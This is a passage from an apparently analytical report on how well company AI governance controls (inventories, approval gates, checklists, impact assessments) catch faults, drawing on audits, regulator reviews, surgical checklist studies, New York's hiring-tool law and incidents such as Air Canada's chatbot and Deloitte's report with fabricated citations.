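The Dutch audit allows a rough version of this calculation. Only 5% of the 433 systems that organisations reported to the Netherlands Court of Audit were in the government's public Algorithm Register, which suggests that the register covered a similar share of all government AI. The gap is less serious than it looks because organisations do not have to register every system, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes, and 167 of the systems were still experimental. Even so, the Dutch cabinet acknowledged in August 2025 that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web (2025).

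### What a complete list can do

Better inventory coverage is valuable mainly because other controls depend on it. A company can't assign a risk tier to a system or schedule a test of it until someone has identified the system and its owner. An inventory also helps a company respond faster when a supplier announces a fault in its model. But with 60% coverage, the retailer might quickly find only three in five of the affected products and have to search for the rest while customers were still using them.

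An inventory can also save work. Two IRS units each have an AI tool that analyses the same tax form for possible audit issues. Officials in one unit said they might have avoided some of the work on their newer tool if they had known sooner about the other unit's tool.

But an inventory doesn't detect faulty behaviour. The entry for the refund assistant would list the same owner, supplier and purpose even if the assistant wrongly told every shopper that sale goods were returnable. The Dutch organisations could name the AI systems they used, but for 35% of those systems they did not know whether the system was performing as expected, in some cases because they had never set a goal for it.

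## Approval gates and how often they stop anything

A company can learn from an inventory that it has a refund assistant, but someone still has to find the assistant's faults and act on them. Many companies leave this to an approval gate. Some gates refuse almost nothing. Whether those gates are useful depends on what reviewers do besides refusing, and on how many of the proposals they see are faulty.

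### Three ways a gate can work

Reviewers can prevent a failure by refusing a proposal, requiring changes before approval, or deterring people from submitting weak proposals. At the retailer, the legal manager could turn down the refund assistant, or approve it on condition that the team first tests it on questions about sale goods. Or the team, knowing that the manager always asks for test results, could run the tests and fix the error before submitting the proposal. All of these prevent the failure, but only a refusal lowers the approval rate.

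A review panel at Stanford University approved every proposal in its first year but still changed many of them. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the panel looked for risks to society in 41 proposals for AI research. Researchers could not receive their grants until they had completed the review. The panel sent back 16 proposals, including all six of the large ones, before approving them. One team, which was planning AI tutors, then committed to a design that assumes a teacher in the room and to tests with diverse groups.

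Some of the changes were weaker. A team that wanted to detect stress at work passed the review after promising to explain its privacy features in its papers, which would do little to stop an employer from misusing the technology. In a survey of lead researchers on the smaller grants, 58% of those who replied said the review had influenced their project's design. But 12 of the 35 didn't reply, and nobody measured what the researchers would have done without the review. Some had chosen this grant programme because of the review.

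A research ethics committee in Kyrgyzstan had a similar record. It refused none of 138 applications, but it approved only 55% on first submission without recommendations, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*.

Deterrence is harder to see in approval rates. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for secret surveillance, approved 99% of wiretap applications, Texas Public Radio (2013) reported. The court said in its *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013) that 24.4% of matters over three months had changed substantively because of its questions or actions. The approval rate also excludes applications that the government altered or withheld before final submission, often after an indication that a judge would refuse, according to a passage quoted in Vote Smart's *FISA Court*. The court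 had an interest in not looking like a rubber stamp, but it is right that the approval rate doesn't reflect these changes.

A strict gate may also lead people to bypass it. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) describes a survey of 500 leaders at large US technology companies, who reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight. EY sells advice on AI governance, and the survey doesn't separate teams that avoided a gate from teams that had none.

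The data ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police in England provides examples closer to company AI. It reviews tools proposed by the force's data lab and can recommend anything from approval to rejection. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) examines the committee's effects. One model was meant to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. The committee repeatedly objected that a figure of 54% for the model's predictions was too low, and the police shelved the project partly for that reason. The model later turned out to have a coding error, and the real figure was much lower, so the committee had been right to distrust the model even though it had not found the error.

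The committee also got the police to change a second model, which no longer uses records of searches that found nothing. In 2020 the lab itself dropped a flawed project before the committee had to give advice, according to minutes from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020). The prospect of review might have deterred the lab, or the lab might have dropped the project anyway.

These examples come from a study whose lead author chairs the committee, and much of its evidence comes from interviews with people involved in the committee's work. No public document systematically records whether the police followed the committee's advice.

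### Outside committees and peer review

An approval gate can be a committee outside the team or *peer review*, in which a colleague who works on the same product checks a change before release. Neither is a substitute for independent validation. For peer review at the retailer, another member of the customer-service team could open the assistant and ask about a sale-price coat. This colleague knows the product and can check every small change, but has the same deadline and manager as the person who made it. A committee is less dependent on the sponsor and may know more about law or security, but it usually meets only occasionally and often reviews documents instead of the system.

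Peer review works poorly for risks that nobody on the team takes seriously. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a field study of one organisation, found that developers largely ignored its templates for assessing responsible AI (RAI), even though a supportive governance team offered coaching. One developer said she would use the templates only if the organisation made them mandatory. A data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. A peer reviewer with the same attitude would probably have approved the project.

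Much also depends on senior managers. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) draws on 25 interviews and a survey of over 300 people in product management, whose decisions often determine what a team releases. Uncertainty and a sense that nobody in particular was responsible held them back. Where leaders were committed and the organisation had principles, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely. This is the largest correlation in the study, but it may also reflect careful product managers preferring to work for careful companies.

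### What happened to a million software changes

Much better data exist for ordinary software than for AI. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed over one million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. The FCA collected data from 23 firms on their changes and the resulting incidents, sent a confidential questionnaire to board members, and held workshops. It also examined the full change and incident logs of four additional firms.

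Firms usually send changes they consider high-risk or high-impact to a *change advisory board*, a committee that assesses, authorises and schedules changes.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some refused none all year. The FCA questioned the boards' effectiveness and suggested that many perform "flight control" rather than assurance. The number of changes may be part of the reason. The firms averaged about 3,000 major changes each, or a dozen every working day, so a board that saw them all could not have examined many closely.

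Major changes got more scrutiny than others and failed more than twice as often. Firms scrutinise these changes because they are risky, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that scrutiny is ineffective. Workshop participants attributed it to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts.

The FCA's data don't show how many incidents the boards prevented, because they don't include similar changes that went ahead without review. Review prevented more than half of the incidents if 8% of major changes would have caused one without it, but none if the rate would still have been 3.8%.

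Firms rush some of the checks on emergency changes, but these changes caused slightly fewer incidents than the average change. This doesn't show that less review is safer. The FCA suggested that staff may take more care in an emergency, or may not record a new incident when one is already open for the problem they are trying to fix.

A firm could get better evidence by comparing changes just above its threshold for "major" with changes just below it. The two groups should be about equally risky, but only the changes above the threshold go to the board. If those changes fail less often, the board is probably helping.

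The review also found some support for governance. The proportion of changes that led to incidents was lower at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. It was also lower at firms that managed risks continuously as part of daily project work, rather than periodically or only when a need arose. Firms with fewer incidents also drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand what a change might affect. This may be an argument for a committee, if its members have that range of knowledge.

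Automation, smaller and more frequent releases, and less reliance on old technology were also correlated with success. All these correlations come from a small number of firms and may have a common cause. A well-run firm probably keeps its governance stable for longer and replaces its old systems sooner. The results are still some evidence against the view that governance only adds paperwork, but they don't show which part of governance helps.

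The percentages don't apply to AI. A bad software change often causes an outage that staff notice within hours, while an assistant that gives wrong refund advice keeps running without setting off an alarm, so a similar count for AI would miss more of the failures. The AI figures would also be hard to interpret for the same reason, since companies send their riskiest AI systems to the strictest review too.

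### What an approval rate can reveal

Reviewers at an approval gate can approve nine proposals in ten and still catch most of the faulty ones, if most proposals are sound. Suppose 100 of 2,000 proposals are faulty, and reviewers detect 80% of the faulty ones but wrongly refuse 5% of the sound ones. They refuse 80 faulty proposals and 95 sound ones, and approve the other 1,825, or about 91%. Only 20 of the approved proposals, or 1.1%, are faulty, compared with 5% without the gate.

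The next table compares this gate with three others that receive the same 2,000 proposals.

| What the reviewers do | Approval rate | Faulty proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 80% of faults and refuse those proposals, along with 5% of sound ones | 91% | 20 | 1.1% |
| Refuse 175 proposals at random | 91% | about 91 | 5.0% |
| Detect 80% of faults and have the teams fix them | 100% | 20 | 1.0% |
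| Approve everything unread | 100% | 100 | 5.0% |

A good gate and a useless one can therefore have the same approval rate, and a lower rate isn't necessarily better. In the first row, 95 of the 175 refusals are mistakes, so more than half of the refused teams would be right to complain.

An approval rate is more informative alongside the failure rate after release. Suppose a change advisory board approves 90 of 100 major changes and 3.8% of those cause an incident, so about 3.4 failures get through. Even if all ten refused changes would have failed, the board's refusals caught 10 of 13.4 failures, or 75%. At the same failure rate, a board that refuses one change in 100 can catch at most 21% by refusing. Any other benefit must come from requiring alterations or from deterrence. The FCA reports how often the boards approved changes, but not how often they demanded alterations first.

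To judge an approval gate, a company needs to know what share of faulty proposals reviewers detect, what share of sound ones they wrongly refuse, and how many faults remain in the systems they approve. It can measure the first two by planting faults in some proposals, and the third by having approved systems tested independently. It should also record the changes reviewers demand and check whether teams made them.

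GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes a planted-fault test of the review boards that protect people in medical research. Undercover US government investigators submitted a fictitious medical device with fake specifications that matched examples of "significant risk" devices in official guidance. They also falsely claimed that the US Food and Drug Administration had already cleared it for sale. One board approved human testing without verifying this information, and its records described the device as "probably very safe". Two other boards refused because of safety concerns. Three boards are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the test showed that a reviewer can take the applicant's word for an important claim. The retailer's legal manager also relies on the applicant's word when approving a form with four ticked boxes.

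### When the approved system changes

A gate can detect only faults that exist during the review. If the retailer later shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 without updating the assistant's copy of the policy, the change doesn't automatically trigger another review by the legal manager, and the approval on file still looks valid. The same is true if the supplier replaces the model or staff use the assistant for something new.

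Frequent updates can quickly make an approval unreliable. As an invented example, suppose a supplier updates its model every month, and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. Even if the original review was perfect, the chance of at least one such fault within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) shows that outdated approvals were already a problem in December 2023, the date of its data. Most of the 624 AI uses in its data were cautious, and AI generally assisted human decisions instead of replacing them. But 57% of the uses were less than two years old or still in development, and governance did not always keep up. A few firms reported testing models only before and during deployment, and reviewed them later only if something triggered it.

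Two of the firms had models that predict whether a customer will default on a loan. At one, the supplier recalibrated the scores, and the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing". It also did not record the change's effects. At the other, weekly monitoring picked up unexpected scores. The firm looked for the cause, fixed the problem, and found that it had not affected any customers. An approval gate would not have helped either firm at that point, because both models were already in use.

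New rules may not reach old systems either. One insurer had begun requiring teams to consider telling customers about AI, but had not applied this to a model already affecting customers' claims. ASIC examined the firms' governance and did not test the outcomes of individual uses, so its report shows gaps in control but not how much harm they caused.

When APRA reviewed large financial firms in late 2025, they were moving from internal tools to AI that deals with customers. In its April 2026 letter, the regulator wrote that they still relied on point-in-time assurance and sample checks, which it called "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few firms had continuous validation or monitoring that would detect problems quickly. Contracts often lagged behind practice, and APRA found little evidence of specific terms on model updates or on telling the customer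 about incidents.

The criticism applies even to AI models that don't learn while in use. The model behind the refund assistant may stay the same until the supplier replaces it, but its answers can become wrong when the refund policy changes, and a single test can miss errors that appear only with certain wordings.

APRA also found that many company boards were still developing the technical knowledge they needed to challenge management on AI. They relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, without examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. Vendors want to make the sale and usually describe the current version of the product, so a board that approves AI on this basis has no independent evidence about that version and no assurance about later ones. APRA's letter doesn't say how many firms had each weakness, and its findings come from selected large institutions. Smaller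 firms may well do worse because they have fewer specialists.

Companies that buy software have the same trouble with their suppliers. Most firms in the FCA review did not effectively track changes made by third parties, and said that suppliers often failed to tell them about changes. A Cedars-Sinai executive quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows* described a related problem, saying that many AI companies lack robust tools to validate or monitor performance on the hospital system's own data. Cedars-Sinai built its own tools.

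One remedy is to give approvals an expiry date. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a paper on medical AI, recommends that an approval specify the system's purpose, users and degree of autonomy, and remain valid only while those conditions hold. Reviewers would reassess the system at set intervals and after any material change. Someone outside the team that runs the system should also be able to trigger a review, so that reviews don't depend on the team reporting its own problems. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that a hospital should keep its own record of the version in use. Without one, the hospital might not notice that its supplier had replaced the model. Neither paper provides evidence that expiry dates reduce harm.

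A second review helps only if the reviewers recognise a problem. The West Midlands committee received an evaluation of a model that predicted which offenders would move on to serious crime. The model's precision had fallen to 0.38 since the initial tests, meaning that 62 of every 100 people it flagged were false alarms. Oswald and colleagues found that the minutes record no comment from the committee on the drop, though the minutes are not a full transcript and the lab was already rebuilding the model, with better initial results. A committee is less likely to overlook such a figure if it has decided in advance how low precision may fall before the police must stop using the model.

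### Who may refuse

Reviewers who find a serious fault still need someone with the power to stop the system. About ten months after one firm in ASIC's review started using a credit model, an internal report to a senior committee described the model as a "black box" whose scores nobody could explain. The firm kept using it for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. The model had been stable, according to the report, which may be why the firm didn't replace it sooner. But the firm had little ability to monitor it, and the scores could lead to customers being refused credit.

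In EY's survey, 50% of technology leaders said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt important or revenue-generating projects that fail safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said the board or chief executive had to intervene or approve the halt. The respondents worked at companies with at least 5,000 employees, so the results may not apply to smaller ones.

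The 50% figure probably overstates how many governance leaders can stop a project in practice. The survey asked business leaders, not the governance staff who would have to do it, and formal authority is hard to use against a project the chief executive wants. In the same survey, 85% said their company puts speed to market ahead of exhaustive checks before launch. The survey does not show how often anyone halted a project. Requiring the chief executive's approval to stop a project can work if the chief executive listens and decides quickly, but it gives the project's sponsor a second chance to argue for release.

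Duke University (2024) reports that in hospitals, too, the final decision may lie with senior executives or the business owners who buy a tool, and argues that decision-makers need to take governance bodies' recommendations seriously. Michigan Medicine gives its clinical AI committee a stronger position. The committee endorses a technology only if all voting members present agree, so any one of them can block endorsement. This keeps a lone expert who has spotted a fault from being outvoted, but it also lets one overcautious member hold up a useful tool.

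Review bodies can also influence projects that they have no formal power to stop. The West Midlands committee cannot stop anything, since the chief constable makes the final decision. But one police representative complained that tools the lab had built were not in use because staff were waiting for permission they did not need. Stanford's panel could not veto a grant either, because the funding programme made the final decision. The panel had influence because researchers needed to complete its review to get their money.

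Companies also need someone who can switch an AI system off. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), only 32% of respondents believed their organisation could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident. One in five did not know who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

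## Checklists and the kinds of fault they can detect

Reviewers at an approval gate mostly read what a team has written on its form, so the faults they can detect depend on what the form asks for. A checklist can contain three kinds of item:

- A *task* is something the team does on the spot, such as switching off an AI system's write access to a database.
- A *test-backed claim* is a statement that comes with a test result, which a reviewer can inspect.
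- An *attestation*, such as "bias has been considered", rests only on the team's word.

The next table gives one item of each kind for the retailer's refund assistant and its error about sale goods.

| Kind of item | Example | Would it expose the wrong refund rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Remove the assistant's permission to change customers' orders | No, but it limits the damage from other faults |
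| Test-backed claim | The assistant answered at least 97% of 200 refund questions correctly (attach questions and answers) | Yes, if enough of the questions are about sale goods |
| Attestation | The team has considered the risk of inaccurate answers | Only if the item prompts someone to try the assistant |

If only four of the 200 test questions are about sale goods, the assistant could get all four wrong and still pass with 98%. The retailer should therefore set a separate limit for sale goods and include more than a few questions about them. If the assistant gives the wrong answer to only 10% of wordings, five randomly chosen questions have a 41% chance of revealing the error (1 − 0.9⁵), and 20 have an 88% chance.

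The same sentence can be an attestation or a test-backed claim, depending on whether the reviewer can see the test. The retailer's original form had a box for whether the team had checked the assistant's answers against the refund policy. The legal manager saw only a tick, which was an attestation. If the team had attached the questions it used in the check, the manager could have noticed that none of them mentioned a sale.

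### The evidence from surgery

The best-known evidence that checklists can prevent serious harm comes from surgery. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues published a study of a 19-item surgical checklist, supported by the World Health Organization (WHO), at eight hospitals around the world. The checklist was meant to improve communication within surgical teams and make care more consistent, according to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*. Deaths and complications fell sharply after the hospitals introduced it, and the UK and Canada soon made such checklists mandatory.

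*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined the adoption of these checklists across a whole province. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. The researchers compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced its checklist, adjusting for differences such as patients' age and other illnesses.

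| | Eight hospitals (2009) | 101 Ontario hospitals (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The Ontario figures include deaths outside hospital within 30 days of surgery, while the 2009 figures cover only deaths in hospital. The small fall in Ontario could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The checklist may have had a modest benefit, but the result is hard to reconcile with deaths falling by almost half.

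One explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the work. From mid-2010 the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes an editorial in which the patient safety expert Lucian Leape doubted such figures. In a study of a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose checklist was fully completed, but did not fall among those whose checklist was only partly completed. Much of that contrast probably reflects differences between the patients, since staff may, for example, skip items when a patient arrives in critical condition.

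Ontario also did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of programme to introduce the checklist. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that covered the whole hospital stay.

The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff who know that researchers are watching may work more carefully. Hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. Of 101 hospitals in Ontario, six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant results among that many hospitals, so one hospital's success is weak evidence that the checklist works.

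Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, since about 61% of the operations were day surgery. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the fall in deaths was not statistically significant even among emergency operations, where the death rate was over 4%.

Later research is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a large Scottish study in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, which makes it less likely that hospital care was simply getting better. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the checklist may not account for the whole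 fall. Checklists probably save lives when surgical teams use them as intended, but a mandate with self-reported compliance doesn't ensure that teams use them that way.

### Why AI is harder to put on a checklist

Many kinds of surgical error are known in advance and can happen in any hospital, such as operating on the wrong side, forgetting an antibiotic or leaving a sponge inside the patient. The surgical team can check for each of these in seconds, with the patient in front of them, and most items on the checklist are tasks to complete. If the checklist works, fewer patients should die in the weeks after surgery, and hospitals already count deaths.

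The refund error depends on one shop's policy, so nobody writing a general AI checklist could have listed it. This is a common problem. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to make their AI fair, safe and accountable, and more than 100 of them found the available tools and guidelines too abstract for real products. A retailer can write its own checklist item about sale goods, but only if someone there has thought of them.

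Some AI faults recur across companies. For example, teams give systems more permissions than they need, or leave customers with no way to reach a human. The surgical evidence is most relevant to these faults, because a team can check for them on the spot. But it shows only that such a checklist could help, and a check before release covers the system only at that time.

### What happens when AI teams use checklists

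Research on AI checklists mostly records what people think of them. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

In an influential early study, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with people who build AI. They worked with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. They asked how these practitioners handled fairness problems, what they wanted from a checklist and how their organisations might introduce one. They warned that people may misuse checklists that don't meet practitioners' needs. The study helped show how to design a checklist, but it did not show how many unfair systems one would catch.

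*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines how practitioners adapt a general fairness checklist to their own products. Deng and colleagues report that data scientists and product managers rewrote items and built them into their existing work, whereas earlier studies had rarely found fairness checklists in daily use. By adapting its checklist, the retailer could add a question about sale goods. A team could also remove an inconvenient question, so someone outside the team should approve the changes.

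Many companies use a longer form called an *impact assessment*, in which a team describes whom a system could harm and how. Researchers have mainly tested whether these forms are easy to use. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), 15 interns at a large technology company tried one for a week. In half-hour interviews for *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), eight practitioners and five compliance experts gave their opinions of a completed report on an AI meeting assistant. Volunteers who find a form easy to use may still miss faults, and employees with a deadline may not fill it in properly.

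Researchers observing an organisation for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* saw a data scientist skip the fairness and validation sections of a system design template. She completed only the section on data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. Another team filled in its assessments after the work was done, too late to change it, solely to show clients that it had complied. The researchers observed only one organisation, for about 22 hours, so their findings don't show how common this is.

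*Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024) concludes from interviews that a checklist's usefulness depends on how willing its users are to ask further questions. Seven participants said that practitioners often have no incentive to do so. A data scientist at a consultancy said, "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it".

Better prompts on a form can make people think harder. In a second part of *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, 29 practitioners used a tool that imitated Microsoft's impact assessment form. Some saw surprising and specific stories, written by a language model, about severe harm their own system might cause. They spent ten times as long identifying harms as participants who saw ordinary stories, and named five times as many new categories of harm. This is some of the best evidence that a form can start useful thinking. But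 the researchers measured effort and the range of ideas, and did not check whether the systems had the faults participants imagined.

Few companies seem to publish what their checklists found. One pilot appears in Dataversity's *Your AI Governance Isn’t Broken, Your Checklist Is*, written by the person who designed the checklist. It covered two systems and produced two specific findings:

- One system analysed customers' feelings during conversations with the company. It had looked low-risk until the team mapped its data and found that customers had disclosed health problems and financial hardship.
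- The first live test of an escalation path, the route by which a problem reaches a human, failed because alerts went to a shared inbox that nobody monitored. The team discovered this before deployment.

The second finding would count as a catch if the missed alerts could have led to serious harm. Both findings came from carrying out a check, by tracing data in one case and sending an alert in the other. Someone could have truthfully ticked a box labelled "an escalation path exists" without learning about the inbox.

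The pilot is self-reported, and the author had an interest in its success. The article doesn't report how many faults the checklist missed or compare the results with those of teams that didn't use it. It shows that a checklist can lead a team to a real fault, but not how often this happens.

### When a company decides that a rule doesn't apply

Many forms begin with a question that decides whether the rest applies. This can go wrong when the organisation answering has a reason to say no, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows.

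The law took effect in July 2023 and covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for differences by sex and race, publish the results and notify applicants. In this report's terms, the law requires a test-backed claim. But it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

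For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

We can't conclude that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices by email or posted audits where the students didn't find them. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools, a decision outsiders could not check. The researchers call this "null compliance", because no one can tell from a missing report whether an employer broke the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but each employer had made that decision for itself.

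The published results were also favourable. An *impact ratio* divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in the US. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld unfavourable results, which could help someone sue them. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found 116 public audits by November 2024, but a larger sample doesn't remove the bias that arises when employers choose whether to publish.

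The city's own checks missed problems even in the documents that employers did publish. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

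The city relied on complaints to find other violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Officials will now ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate, which could reveal faults that don't appear in a document.

A company's intake form can have the same weakness. Suppose the retailer asks whether a new tool "makes important decisions about people", and sends it to light review if the answer is no. A recruiter might honestly say that software for ranking job applicants only supports human decisions. But if managers interview only the ten highest-ranked people, the software has in effect rejected everyone else. Unlike New York's officials, the retailer's governance staff can ask to see how recruiters use the rankings. They could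 also require a written reason for each "not applicable" and investigate a random sample of these answers.

### Box-ticking and accountability

Critics say that filling in forms becomes box-ticking, especially when teams lack the time or expertise to do more. Deng and colleagues found this worry among practitioners in several studies. They also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts procedures that satisfy a regulator but barely change its practices or risks. They cite earlier research on US discrimination law, where courts accepted company procedures as evidence of diligence even when little else had changed.

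Defenders reply that a form makes someone responsible for an answer and starts conversations. Some evidence supports this. Deng and colleagues describe companies where good documentation of AI tests counts towards staff performance targets, and practitioners who said a Google design guide had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. In the 2009 surgery study, outcomes improved even though teams did not complete every item. *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, a newsletter from the consultancy Patient Safety Solutions, describes a debate over whether the checklist itself or a change in hospital culture caused the improvement. If it was the culture, the conversations mattered more than completing the checklist. But Ontario's experience suggests that a mandate alone may not produce such conversations.

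No study in the review by Deng and colleagues seems to have compared the three kinds of item directly, so any ranking of them involves judgement. The evidence supports the defenders most clearly on tasks that address a known, recurring fault, provided someone can see whether the team has done them. The case for test-backed claims is mainly that a reviewer can look for gaps in the evidence, though finding them takes skill and time, as New York's 32 reviews showed. The critics are mostly right about attestations, because the people who most need the prompt are the least likely to take it seriously, and a reviewer who sees only a tick can't tell whether the team was careful.

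An attestation can still help if a reviewer uses it to start a discussion. It also records who gave the answer, which can help an investigation after a failure. But where a test is possible, the company should ask for one. The retailer could require its team to ask the assistant 50 refund questions in fluent English, repeat them with common language-learner mistakes, and report the difference in accuracy, instead of attesting that "bias has been considered". Some important questions can't be tested this way, such as whether customers in financial difficulty should have to deal with a chatbot at all. On those, the retailer would probably learn more from a ten-minute conversation between the sponsor and someone with the power to refuse approval.

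## Documented incidents that controls caught or missed

Companies rarely publish what their reviewers asked, so outsiders usually can't tell which checks an AI system went through before it failed. The record is fuller for seven well-known cases, though it still has large gaps. Four are failures that controls missed, and three are projects that a company stopped. Most became public because the company is famous or the fault was embarrassing, so they can't show how often controls work. But some do show which step failed: coverage, version match, detection or action.

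### Wrong answers that someone could have looked up

Air Canada's website had almost the same fault as the invented refund assistant. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The policy page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied in time and did not get the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

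The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", but the ruling contains no evidence about the airline's internal controls. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, or supply the contract terms the airline was relying on. It may have had a review process and chosen not to describe it in a dispute over C$880. We therefore can't tell whether the chatbot skipped review, someone changed it or the policy later, or reviewers missed the error.

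The fault came to light through a customer complaint rather than a company control. In February 2023, almost three months after booking, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The known loss is small, but the ruling doesn't show how many other customers got the same answer.

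A much better documented case is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on whether an IT system that applies welfare rules followed the law and the department's policy. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. The work cost about US$290,000, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of it.

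The department did have a process for approving AI use, which Deloitte described in a letter that officials later released (Department of Finance, *Deloitte Letter*, 2025). Deloitte had submitted a proposal listing the AI tools it might use, the risks and how it would limit them. After an internal assessment, the department consented to a tool based on ChatGPT for analysing computer code.

The errors in the references came from a different use of AI. Shortly before issuing the report, the team used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI platform to format citations and shorten a summary of a court case. It's unclear from the letter whether the department's consent covered this. If it didn't, this was a failure of coverage, because the department had assessed the difficult, unusual use of AI but not the routine one that introduced the errors, which may have seemed too trivial to mention.

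Detection failed as well. Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against the source materials. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. Deloitte's instructions were sensible, but nothing in the letter suggests that anyone had to show a reviewer that each cited work existed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released emails in which a journalist wrote that a welfare academic had noticed a significant number of errors. Five days after contacting Deloitte, the journalist sent the department more questions, this time about court cases.

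On 2 September Deloitte wrote that it had completed a further review. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version, dated 26 September, and replaced it with another on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The department did not explain what the February update corrected, so those errors may have had nothing to do with AI.

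This failure was embarrassing, but perhaps not one that matters in the sense used here. The department described the September changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. The failure would have been much more serious if an invented judgment had led officials to change how they treat welfare recipients, but there is no sign that it did.

### A forgotten account at McDonald's supplier

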